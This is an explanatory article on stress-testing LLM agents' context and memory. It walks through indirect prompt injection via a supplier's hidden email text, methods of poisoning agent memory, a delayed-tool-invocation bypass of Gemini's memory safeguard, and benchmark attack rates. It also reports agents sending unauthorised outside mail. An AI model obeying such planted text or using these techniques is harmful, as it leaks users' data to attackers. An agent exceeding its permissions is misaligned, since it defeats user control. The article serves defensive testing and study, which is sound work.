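# Stress-testing the memory and context of LLM agents: prompt injection, drift and grounding failure

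## How an agent's context and memory are put together

An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, observe the results and act again. People use agents to write and test code, sort mail and search files. The model itself only turns one stretch of text into another. The code around it, called the harness, builds its prompt, runs its tools and manages its history and memory. At each step the harness assembles a context, the full sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model receives. The context window is the maximum length of that sequence. A session is one continuous run of the agent, starting from a fresh context.

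Stress-testing an agent means deliberately changing its context and observing what the agent does. The change may be hostile, such as an email with hidden instructions, or innocent, such as a conversation that lasts for hours. Either can make the agent fail, largely because of what the context contains and who wrote each part.

### One request, step by step

For example, an office assistant agent at a manufacturing firm reads an employee's mail, searches the firm's documents, sends mail, and keeps notes between sessions. The employee has told it never to send mail outside the company. This is a side constraint, a user's rule about how the agent may do a task, which stays in force for the rest of the session. The employee has put the rule in a file that the harness loads in every session, so it applies to later sessions too.

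The employee asks the assistant to find out what delivery dates a supplier now proposes and to send the project team a summary. The harness builds a context and passes it to the model, which outputs a request to search the employee's email. The harness runs the search, appends three emails to the context and calls the model again. The second output is a request for the contract. The third is a request to send a summary to three colleagues, whose names come from an old note. The fourth is a request to save a new note about the supplier's dates. The fifth is a message to the employee with no tool call, so the turn ends after five calls to the model.

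Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the same cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, notes that a single turn can run to hundreds of tool calls, and that each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one as its opening part. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, who examined the harnesses of 12 agents, put the step into a formula. Let $C_i$ be the context at round $i$, $T_i$ the tool calls that the model requests after reading it, and $E$ the environment in which the tools run. Then

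$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i; E)$$

The harness may also add the model's own replies. It has to send all of this again with each call because the calls are independent. Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) point out in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that the agent's decisions depend on earlier ones but the model keeps no state between calls, so the context has to hold that state.

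### The layers of the context

By the afternoon the assistant's context has seven kinds of text in it.

| Layer | In the office assistant | Who wrote it | When it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's job and manner of working | The vendor | Start of the session |
| Rule files | "No mail leaves the company" | The employee or the firm | Start of the session |
| Tool descriptions | What mail search, document search, sending and note-taking do | The tools' developers | Start, or when a task needs them |
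| Recalled memories | Who belongs to the project team | The agent, in earlier sessions | Start, or after a search |
| Summarised history | The morning's work in short form | A model | After compaction |
| Tool results | The supplier's mails, the contract | Anyone who can send the employee a mail or file a document | During the run |
| User message | The request about delivery dates | The employee | Each turn |

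Harnesses sort and load these sources of context in different ways, with no common standard. Li and colleagues describe each source by its content, role and scope. The role sets the text's rank. OpenAI's models distinguish five roles, from most to least authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The scope is whether the text applies to everything the user does, to one project or to one session. Some sources load at launch and others during a run. According to Bolin, Codex gives the user's instruction files the role "user", the same rank as a typed request, while the description of the shell tool's permissions gets the role "developer". The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt from six modules, one of which is memory from earlier sessions.

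Most of an agent's context at any moment is text that the user has never looked at, and the user's own words make up very little of it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, gives illustrative token counts for a typical session. The system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, the project's rule file 1,800 and the agent's own notes 680. With a few smaller items, about 7,850 tokens are in place before the user types anything. The user's request adds 45, and the four files the agent then reads add 6,900. An office assistant would have different counts, but the proportions are probably similar.

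### One sequence, with no enforced boundary

The harness marks where each message begins and ends, but the marks are themselves tokens. A tool result goes into the same token stream as the system prompt and the role markers (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Same Bytes, Different Authority*). The model computes the next token from the entire sequence, and nothing in that computation stops a sentence in the supplier's mail from having the effect of a command. Roles therefore don't work like permissions in an operating system, where a file marked as data cannot run as a program.

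In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with attacks on databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and some databases executed them. The fix was the parameterised query, which passes the form's content to the database so that the database never treats it as a command. David C argues that language models have no place to apply such a fix, because internally there is "only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

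Providers can train models to give higher roles priority over lower ones, which makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a tool result but doesn't rule it out. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker largely by the style of the text, even when the role marker indicates a different one.

The employee's own rule, "No mail leaves the company", is also unenforced text, though the model will usually follow it. Anthropic describes rule files and the agent's notes in Claude Code as "context, not enforced configuration", and tells users who want to block an action for certain to use a hook, a piece of code that the harness runs before the tool call. For the office assistant, the hook would be a few lines that compare each recipient's address with the firm's domain. Few rules seem to be enforced by code in this way.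 *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of rule files in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

### Long-term memory

The note naming the project team came from an earlier session, whose context is gone. The note survived because the assistant has a long-term memory, a store that lasts across sessions and that the agent writes to and later reads from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines such a memory as a triple $(S, W, R)$, where $S$ is the store. The write function $W$ takes the current context and produces a change to the store. The retrieval function $R$ takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries. In the office assistant, $S$ is a folder of notes, $W$ covers whatever leads the agent to save a note, and $R$ is the search that finds the note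 again and places it in the context.

The write function can run without a command from the user. Dash and colleagues list four triggers: an explicit instruction to save, a standing policy in the system prompt (such as saving whatever seems relevant), compaction, and the end of a task that the agent judges worth turning into a reusable procedure. The note about the supplier's dates came from a standing policy, without a request from the user. Many systems also run consolidation, which merges or rewrites stored entries, so that two notes about the project team become one.

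Dash and colleagues sort the content of the store into factual, experience and procedural memory. A factual memory records, for example, that Ana, Ruth and Tomas form the project team. An experience memory might record that searching the contracts by order number worked last time and searching by supplier name did not. A procedural memory is a saved set of steps, such as those for reporting on deliveries (search the mail, compare with the contract, write to the team). An error in a procedure is likely to do more harm than an error elsewhere, since the agent loads the steps and carries them out. All three kinds may be ordinary text in the same folder, but Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a procedure may derive from several past runs at once. They also write that how an auditor can trace or correct a memory depends on the form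 in which the system stores it.

How a memory gets back into the context matters as much as what it contains. The agent Hermes copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. If the office assistant worked like Hermes, the note about the project team would be present even when the employee asked about the canteen, and it would be in the highest-ranking part of the context, whatever its origin. If it worked like OpenClaw, the note would have no effect until a query matched it, and a badly worded query might miss it. Loading memory at the start also requires a size limit. Claude Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes, whichever comes first. For saved procedures, harnesses often combine the two methods, putting names and short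 descriptions into every session and loading the full text only when the agent decides to use a procedure.

A bigger context window does not replace any of this. It helps the agent recall earlier parts of the same session, but Lin and colleagues note that the harness does not automatically keep the window's contents for the next session.

### Compaction

By mid-afternoon the assistant has read sixty mails and a dozen contracts, and the context is close to its limit. The harness now has to compact the context by replacing older parts with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the harness checks at the end of every cycle whether the accumulated context has passed a threshold. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, give 95% of the allowed window as an example threshold.

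Agents compact their context because the window has a hard limit and because of context rot, in which a model reasons less well as its input grows. The useful window may therefore be much smaller than the official one. Anthropic now offers million-token windows on many of its models, and Claude Code compacts in the same way on those too.

A harness can compact an agent's context by selecting which items to keep or by generating a summary. Selection drops the other items, for instance the oldest messages or the output of old tool calls. To generate a summary, the harness asks a model to write one, and the result may contain sentences that appeared nowhere in the original. Codex generates a summary, while Claude Code first tries measures that take less compute, such as shrinking large tool outputs, and writes a summary if those aren't enough.

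The full transcript usually still exists on disk, but writing a fresh summary from it for each new question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for a session with 800,000 tokens of history and a summary of 100,000 tokens, at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (\$10 per million tokens read and \$50 per million written). Each summary would cost \$13, with \$8 for reading the history and \$5 for writing the summary, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes at 65 tokens a second. Deployed agents therefore carry the existing summary forward and act on that, and the next compaction starts from text that already includes it.

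The harness therefore has to select what to keep before the next question arrives. Tirmazi and colleagues prove a theorem about how small such a summary can be. The smallest summary that can answer a given set of questions within a given error is exactly as long as the shortest message that someone who has seen the history could send to help someone who has seen only the question answer it within that error. They then tested a deployed system, Anthropic's compaction service, by giving it a list of 15,000 items and telling it that every later question would be whether some item was on the list. Even with this notice, answers based on the compacted context were close to random guessing, and a Bloom filter (a compact data structure for such questions) of the same size did much better. Recalling a long list is an unusual task for a summary, so the result probably overstates the loss in ordinary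 office work.

Compaction often doesn't summarize text that was loaded into the context at launch. Claude Code, for example, keeps the system prompt unchanged and rereads the project's main rule file and the agent's notes from disk after compaction. Rules tied to particular folders are missing from the context until the agent next opens a matching file. The employee's rule about outside mail would return in full because it is stored in a file. If the employee had instead typed it into the conversation that morning, it would survive only if the summary included it, and summaries often omit such rules.

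### Where state lives

Shah and Kathrotia distinguish four places where an agent's state is stored. The working context is what the model receives at the next call. The session history is the full transcript of the run, kept outside the prompt. Long-term memory holds what is kept after the run ends. The environment is everything the agent acts on, which for the office assistant means the mailbox, the document archive and the colleagues' inboxes.

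The harness moves content between the environment, the context, the session history and the memory store. An observation brings content, such as an email, from the environment into the context. Context assembly loads rule files, tool descriptions and recalled notes. Compaction moves older turns to the session history and leaves a summary in the context. Memory writes add notes to the store, and consolidation rewrites them. An action changes the environment, for example by sending a summary the assistant has written. Some harnesses can also roll back to an earlier state after a mistake, or delegate a task to a second agent with its own context.

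Shah and Kathrotia want harnesses to keep an audit record of every such transfer. They find that transfers fail by admitting unchecked content, losing something in a rewrite, or restoring only part of an earlier state. The last failure is easy to overlook. If the assistant emails a wrong summary and the employee then rewinds the conversation, the email is still in three inboxes, and the note about the supplier's dates may still be in the memory store.

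### Telling the failures apart

Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the contract to an outside address, and the assistant follows it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the agent's user or operator hides instructions in material the agent reads.

In memory poisoning, false or hostile content gets into long-term memory and affects later sessions. The supplier's email might mention in passing that an outside mailbox belongs to the project team. The assistant saves this as a fact, and three weeks later, in a new session, it copies a summary to that mailbox, even though the email is no longer in its context. According to Dash and colleagues, the main difference from injection is that a poisoned memory needs only one successful write, while an injection has to be present each time it is to work.

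Contextual drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal or instructions during a run, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, the employee asks about delivery dates and then asks forty small follow-up questions. Each answer is a reasonable response to its question, but by the end the assistant is drafting arguments for a lower price and the summary no longer includes the dates.

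Overload occurs when an agent performs worse or follows its rules less reliably because its context or task has grown too long. The assistant follows the rule about outside mail when its context holds five emails, but with four hundred it breaks the rule by replying to the supplier, even though the rule is still in the context unchanged.

A grounding failure is an answer or action that the available evidence does not support. For example, a supplier writes that it hopes to deliver in May, and the assistant reports that the supplier has agreed to 14 May.

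These terms overlap because some name a cause and others a result. Suppose an assistant is given four hundred emails, the two-hundredth of which contains the supplier's firm date, and it reports a date that appears in none of them. This is a grounding failure because the evidence contradicts the answer. If the same assistant gives the right date when it has only five emails to read, the failure is also overload. Identifying overload therefore requires running the shorter test too.

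### What counts as a stress test

In a stress test, the tester does a baseline run, changes one factor for a second run, and checks that a behaviour specified in advance stays the same. For the office assistant, the baseline might be the morning's request with an ordinary email from the supplier. The tester then adds a hidden instruction to that email, puts three hundred earlier messages before the request, or forces a compaction halfway through. The specified behaviour is that the project team receives a correct summary and nothing goes to an outside address. Both conditions are necessary because an assistant that sends no email at all would meet the second.

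Changing only one factor is harder than it sounds. A hidden instruction also makes the mail longer, and a forced compaction shortens the context at the same time as it rewrites it. Zhan and colleagues dealt with a problem of this kind. They wanted to know whether a forged role marker in a tool result has more force when the model receives it as one special token than when it receives the same characters as several ordinary ones. Splitting the marker removes the special token, but it also adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the context, which might affect the model by itself. So they built a control that kept the special token and added the same number of tokens elsewhere in the tool result. With ASR for the attack success rate (here, the share of cases in which the agent called the attacker's tool), their measure was

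$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{matched control}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{split marker})$$

computed on the same cases. Everything except the special token cancels out, or nearly so.

They also ran each configuration three to five times and accepted a difference only if it was statistically significant in every run, because a model's output can vary between runs even on settings meant to remove chance. The same caution applies to the office assistant. If it writes to an outside address in 3 of 100 baseline runs and in 9 of 100 runs with the longer history, the longer history can account for at most the six extra cases, and with so few runs those could also be due to chance.

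## Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

An attacker can steer the office assistant by writing something it will read, without access to the model, the harness or the employee's account. The assistant reads mail from anyone who has the employee's address. Greshake and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, when chatbots had just begun to fetch web pages. They argued that such applications blur the line between data and instructions, so anyone who controls the data can steer the application remotely.

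### From the supplier's mail to the outside address

Before the session starts, an attacker who has taken over the supplier's mailbox writes an ordinary message about delivery dates and adds the white-on-white lines about forwarding the contract.

When the employee asks about delivery dates, the assistant searches the mailbox. The search returns this message because it covers that topic, and the harness appends it to the context. A person would see blank space under the signature, but a harness usually drops the colours when it extracts an email's text, so the model receives the added lines in the same form as the rest. If the model follows the added lines as a command, it next outputs a request to forward the contract. The request is well formed, and the harness runs it with the employee's permissions.

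The assistant may then write a good summary of the delivery dates, and an employee who sees only the summary has no reason to look further. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of workspace agents, APEX-Harm, in which agents often produced the correct deliverable and also took an unauthorised action.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoned memories, use a notation that also suits an attack within one session. A session is a sequence

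$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_K, o_K, r)$$

where $x$ is the user's request, each $a_k$ is an action, $o_k$ is the observation it returns, and $r$ is the final reply. The attacker appends a text $p$ to a single observation, so that the agent receives $o_i \parallel p$ in place of $o_i$, and changes nothing else. The attack succeeds if the agent's actions and reply carry out the attacker's objective. Success on this definition depends on what the agent does. A model that remarks on the suspicious lines and forwards the contract anyway has failed, and one that never mentions them but leaves the contract alone has passed.

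An attack can fail at any stage. The agent may never open the message, or it may read it and carry on with its work. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates these stages. The agent has a browsing task but no internet connection, only a simulated message board full of instructions to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and took none of the improper actions. OpenAI revised this test repeatedly to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

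Most published attack success rates measure how often an agent misbehaves once it has read the hostile text, because testers put that text where the task will lead the agent. The chance that a given hostile email does harm is lower, since many emails go unread.

### Why a jailbreak is a different attack

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants help that the model's training should make it refuse. An indirect injection makes the user the victim, often through an action that is harmless in itself. Forwarding a contract, for example, is routine office work that does damage here only because the wrong person asked for it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is therefore unlikely to help much, because the request doesn't look dangerous.

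OpenAI also tests what it calls direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the system or the developer. In the company's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the previous model as also more resistant to direct attacks. The comparison is loose because the two sets of attacks may differ in difficulty, but indirect attacks are plausibly harder to resist because an agent has to use what it reads. AgentDojo, the benchmark described next, includes legitimate tasks in which the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list from a colleague's mail, and an agent that ignored every instruction in a tool result would fail them.

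### How AgentDojo tests for it

AgentDojo, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack). Each has tools and a stateful environment, so if the agent sends an email, it appears in the sent folder, and if the agent transfers money, the balance falls. The benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a separate set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each task and each goal has its own code to check whether the agent has carried it out. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. In each case, the benchmark inserts the attack text into data that the agent will encounter while doing the user's task.

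The benchmark reports three measures:

- Utility without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when the data is clean.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no side effect that serves the attacker.
- Attack success is the share of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

The two utility measures show when an agent is safe only because it does nothing. They also show damage that attack success misses, and this damage is enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the office. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks on clean data. In 100 security cases, it solves the user's task cleanly in 65, achieves the attacker's goal in 5, and does neither in 30. It would have failed at most 20 of those 30 anyway, so the hostile text stopped it from working in at least 10, perhaps because it noticed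 the text and gave up.

The attacker's goal in an injection test has to be specific, because agents sometimes overstep without any attacker. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol through simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, and found unauthorised external communication at a rate of 12.9%, or 8.4% when the agent had a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation. A test that counted any outside email as a successful injection would include such accidents. An agent is unlikely to meet a more specific goal by accident, such as sending money to a particular account.

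InjecAgent, from earlier in 2024, is simpler. It gives the model a user's request and a ready-made tool result containing the attack, then checks whether the model calls the tool that the attacker wants. There is no environment to change and no user task to finish, so the test takes little compute but cannot measure utility. According to Shah and Kathrotia, an agent built on a frontier model of the time followed the injected instructions in about a quarter of cases. That agent used ReAct prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. In AgentDojo's first results, attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and no model solved more than about two thirds of the tasks even without an attack.

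Those scores come from models that few people still use. OpenAI has also dropped two of its older injection evaluations because recent models score too well on them for the results to be informative.

### Rates for the models of 2026

An attack success rate means little without the setting, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. Safeguards here are protections outside the model, such as classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. The figures below come from OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6, and a report by the agency Digital Applied (2026) on the June card for Claude Fable 5. The OpenAI card includes results from the company's own automated attacks and from Gray Swan, a security firm that also ran the public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026).

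| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated indirect attacks | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated indirect attacks | Average per query | Not stated | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: coding, tool use, computer use | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan: coding, tool use, computer use | 15 per scenario | Not stated | 27.0% | OpenAI |
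| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | Not stated | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% | VentureBeat |

Both companies released successors in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and these rates may not hold for them.

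In OpenAI's rows, attack success fell from one model to the next by about 94% on the automated attacks and by more than two thirds on Gray Swan's, though the safeguards may account for some of the second drop. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark but scored between two earlier models on tests of coding and computer use.

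The setting can matter more than the model. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical interface it failed on the first attempt more than one time in six. The coding result is therefore almost no help in choosing a model for an office assistant that clicks through web pages. Readers also cannot rank the two companies from this table, because no two of the tests use the same attacks.

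### What happens over many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually send another mail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$ this gives $1 - 0.99^{100} = 1 - 0.366$, or about 63%. Ten attempts would give just under 10%, and 300 would give 95%. By this reckoning, a 1% rate offers little protection against an attacker who can send a few hundred emails.

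Real attempts are not independent, however. They target the same model in much the same situation, so an attack that has failed several times will probably fail again. The same 1% average success rate can also lead to very different results over repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success in every scenario, 100 attempts at each will break about 63% of the scenarios. If attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest, 100 attempts at each will still break only 1%.

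The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 lie between these extremes. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% long before 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so attacks evidently succeeded early in some scenarios and failed on all 200 attempts in others.

Attackers can also learn from failure and change the wording, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. An operator who notices a run of strange emails can reduce that likelihood by blocking the sender. The formula accounts for neither effect, so the success rate over many attempts has to be measured in a test with many attempts.

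This affects how to read the 0.41% reported for Claude Fable 5, which was measured with 200 attempts per scenario. It could be the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, in which case the model is very robust. It could also be the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would then be 56% if attempts were independent, though the true figure would probably be lower for the reasons just given.

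OpenAI reports two attack success rates for GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% per query and 8.5% in Gray Swan's tests with safeguards on. Over 15 independent attempts, the per-query rate would grow to only about 3.1%, and to less if some scenarios are weaker than others. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from stronger attacks or harder settings rather than from the extra attempts.

### A false procedure with no command in it

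Suppose a document on delivery terms, attached to the supplier's message, falsely states that the customer's confirmations are always copied to a certain outside mailbox. The message contains no hidden text and no request, but the assistant treats the statement as true and copies its summary to that address.

Whether this is indirect prompt injection depends on what counts as an instruction. The document contains no imperative, so a filter that looked for commands would find none. Yet an outsider's text has still made the assistant send mail that the employee never asked for, just as a command would have. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, an email that misrepresents where the user wants outgoing invoices sent. They define success only by the agent's actions and reply, so it doesn't matter whether the text is phrased as a command.

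But not every false statement can count, or the term would cover all misinformation. If the supplier falsely writes that it will deliver on 14 May and the assistant reports that date as the supplier's proposal, the assistant has done its job, because the employee wanted to know what dates the supplier proposes and the supplier is the right source for that. This would not be a grounding failure either, since the evidence available to the assistant supports the answer.

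The useful distinction is whether the writer has authority over the matter. A supplier may state its own delivery dates, but it has no authority over who receives the firm's internal mail, whether it phrases the claim as an order or a description. On this view, the false procedure is an injection and the false date is not. Some cases remain unclear. If the employee tells the assistant to follow the supplier's procedure for returning a faulty part, the supplier does have authority, and a forged procedure with a thief's address would also deceive a careful clerk. The forgery is still an attack, but a test that used it would measure how well the agent detects fraud more than whether it keeps data separate from instructions.

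Tests need to include attacks phrased as facts and score them by their effects. A benchmark containing only commands could make an agent look safer than it is, because the agent might have learned to resist only commands.

### What a test of one session misses

AgentDojo starts every case from a fresh environment and ends it when the agent finishes its task. In an office, however, the supplier's mail stays in the mailbox, and every later session that searches for delivery dates can retrieve it again. One planted message may therefore give the attacker a hundred attempts with no further work. MemoryDojo, which builds on AgentDojo's tasks, runs 3 to 60 of them in a row and carries the state of the environment from one to the next.

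The agent may also save what it has read. The usual attack success rate covers only the session in which the agent reads the hostile text, so the false invoice preference would count as one success whether it leaked one invoice or, as Yang and colleagues warn, every invoice from then on.

The test can also record an attack as failed when a later session would show that it succeeded. An assistant that reads the false preference during a task unrelated to invoices sends nothing to the attacker, so the test scores the run as safe, even if the assistant saves the preference and misdirects an invoice the following week.

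## How hostile content gets written into memory

A false invoice preference can misdirect a later invoice only if the assistant saves it first. Dash and colleagues split the attack into three steps: the agent must write to memory during its normal work, the entry must include the attacker's content, and a later session must retrieve the entry. The first two steps depend on what the attacker can access and how the harness selects what to keep.

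### What the attacker controls

AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, requires direct write access to the memory database. The attacker plants an entry and chooses a trigger, a short string that makes the agent retrieve the entry whenever the string appears in a query. MINJA, from 2025, requires only that the attacker can send the agent ordinary queries. These lead the agent to store chains of false reasoning, which it reuses when someone else asks the question the attacker targeted.

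*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) calls both assumptions impractical because the attacker would need access to the memory store or the user's credentials. This objection is fair for the office assistant, which serves one employee, but weaker for an assistant that keeps one memory for a whole Slack channel, since any member's message can end up in the store. A careless installation can also allow direct access. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a starter toolkit for Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore gave each agent permission to read and alter the memories of every other agent in the same account. Amazon replied that nobody should use these default permissions in production.

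Dash and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can only place text in web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs that the agent will read. This attacker can't see or edit the memory, change the system prompt, write as the user or observe the agent's reasoning. The criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox has the same limits but can draw on what a business partner knows. Torres and colleagues distinguish complete outsiders from business partners and employees, who can write more convincing messages because they know colleagues' names and current projects.

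These assumptions greatly affect the results. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested both older attacks on a personal assistant, limiting AgentPoison's attacker to chat. When the store kept every text word for word, AgentPoison succeeded on 72% of the queries meant to trigger it and MINJA on 45%. With Mem0, a memory system that stores only the facts it extracts from a conversation, the rates fell to 2% and 3%.

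### Four routes into the store

An attacker can use any of the four memory-write triggers that Dash and colleagues list. The resulting channels also differ in who decides what gets written.

**Explicit instruction.** The agent reads an instruction to save something and saves it, treating the instruction as both the trigger for the write and the authority for its content. Harnesses support this so that users can tell the agent what to remember, but a sentence in an email can have the same effect because nothing in the context enforces the difference between the user's instructions and the email's text. Dash and colleagues call this attack explicit command insertion. In a variant, conditional command insertion, the hostile text instructs the agent to save the content only after the user gives a common reply, such as "yes".

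Delaying a memory write can defeat a safeguard. Google's Gemini generally avoids calling sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while it processes untrusted content. The security researcher Rehberger got around this in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, 2025). A document led Gemini to end its summary with a question and to write to memory once the user answered. When the user replied, Gemini treated the write as the user's own request and stored a false age and opinion. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could have noticed the false entries.

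Businesses already use explicit instructions for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, so the instruction arrives as the user's own message. A filter on tool results wouldn't catch it, and Dash and colleagues exclude this route from their attacker model. Microsoft counted only attempts and gave no success rate, though it noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

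When an agent has a standing policy of retaining whatever seems relevant, any incoming content can trigger a write to memory, and the model decides what qualifies and how to phrase it. In policy-conformant fact injection, the attacker states a falsehood as an ordinary fact about the world or the user. In false precedent insertion, the attacker supplies a fabricated record of a past task, formatted like the agent's own notes, that includes a hostile step among those that "worked".

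*ZoneClaw* (2026) gives an example similar to the supplier's false procedure for delivery confirmations. A user asks an agent to read the unread mail, update its memory and report what is new. One message contains a fake company policy that an outside archive receives a copy of all outgoing mail for audits. The agent stores this with three useful facts from the inbox. In a later session, it adds the archive's address to a message that the user meant for one colleague. A monitoring program had checked the memory update and approved it because keeping copies for auditors seemed legitimate.

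**Compaction.** Some harnesses also save session summaries to long-term memory. A system event, such as a full context window or the end of the session, triggers the save, and the content depends on the compaction prompt and the summarising model. In salience-driven compaction poisoning, the attacker repeats a claim in several places, verbatim or reworded, so that the model treats it as important. The attacker can also influence when compaction happens, because a long document fills the window while the hostile text is still in it.

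In Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), Lu and Chen demonstrated an attack on this channel with a travel assistant they built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. The user asked the assistant to read a web page containing hidden instructions. Its reply looked normal, because the instructions were aimed at the model that would summarise the session afterwards. That model included them in its summary, which Bedrock added to the system instructions of later sessions. When the user booked a trip days later, the assistant silently sent the booking details to the attacker. Lu and Chen had left Amazon's optional guardrails off, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work in a default setup, but not how often it would work with guardrails on. Amazon says that turning them on provides effective protection against such attacks.

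**Experience to skill.** The agent considers saving a procedure after events such as completing a new kind of task, recovering from an error or being corrected by the user, and it judges for itself whether the steps are worth keeping. In skill-procedure insertion, the attacker's text leads the agent to take an extra step during a task, and the agent saves that step along with the legitimate ones. If the office assistant once uploaded a delivery report to an outside address because a document listed this as a normal step, it might do the same with every later delivery report. Hermes also revises its skills after use and treats each step that ran without error as validated, so later versions may depend on the hostile step.

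Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if the raw text contains a pattern that a classifier could find, such as a command to remember something, a condition to be met by the user's reply, or a claim repeated many times. A weak-signal attack has no such pattern. For example, a sentence about where a firm archives its mail reads the same whether it is true or false, so a reader can judge it only by knowing the firm's practices.

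### How often the writes succeed

To measure how often each kind of attack reaches the store, Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 benign ones. Each attack case gives the agent a task, such as handling mail, files or a calendar, along with outside material that contains the hostile text. When the session ends, a second language model compares the entries in the store with the directive that the attacker wanted to plant. Let $w_i$ be 1 if at least one entry in the store after case $i$ encodes that directive, even in other words, and 0 if none does. The attack success rate over $N$ cases is the average

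$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_N}{N}$$

Dash and colleagues ran the tests on OpenClaw and Hermes with default settings.

| Attack class | Channel | Signal | Written by OpenClaw | Written by Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Instruction | Strong | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| Conditional command insertion | Instruction | Strong | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Compaction | Strong | 45.10% | 85.17% |
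| Policy-conformant fact injection | Retention policy | Weak | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| False precedent insertion | Retention policy | Weak | 31.67% | 73.33% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | Experience to skill | Weak | Not applicable | 58.33% |
| Average over classes | | | 34.25% | 66.67% |

On OpenClaw, commands delayed until the user replied succeeded almost four times as often as immediate ones, plausibly because the user appeared to have agreed by then. Hermes was more vulnerable in every class. Excluding the skill attack, which OpenClaw's design rules out, would raise the Hermes average slightly, to 68.33%, so that attack doesn't explain the difference between the averages.

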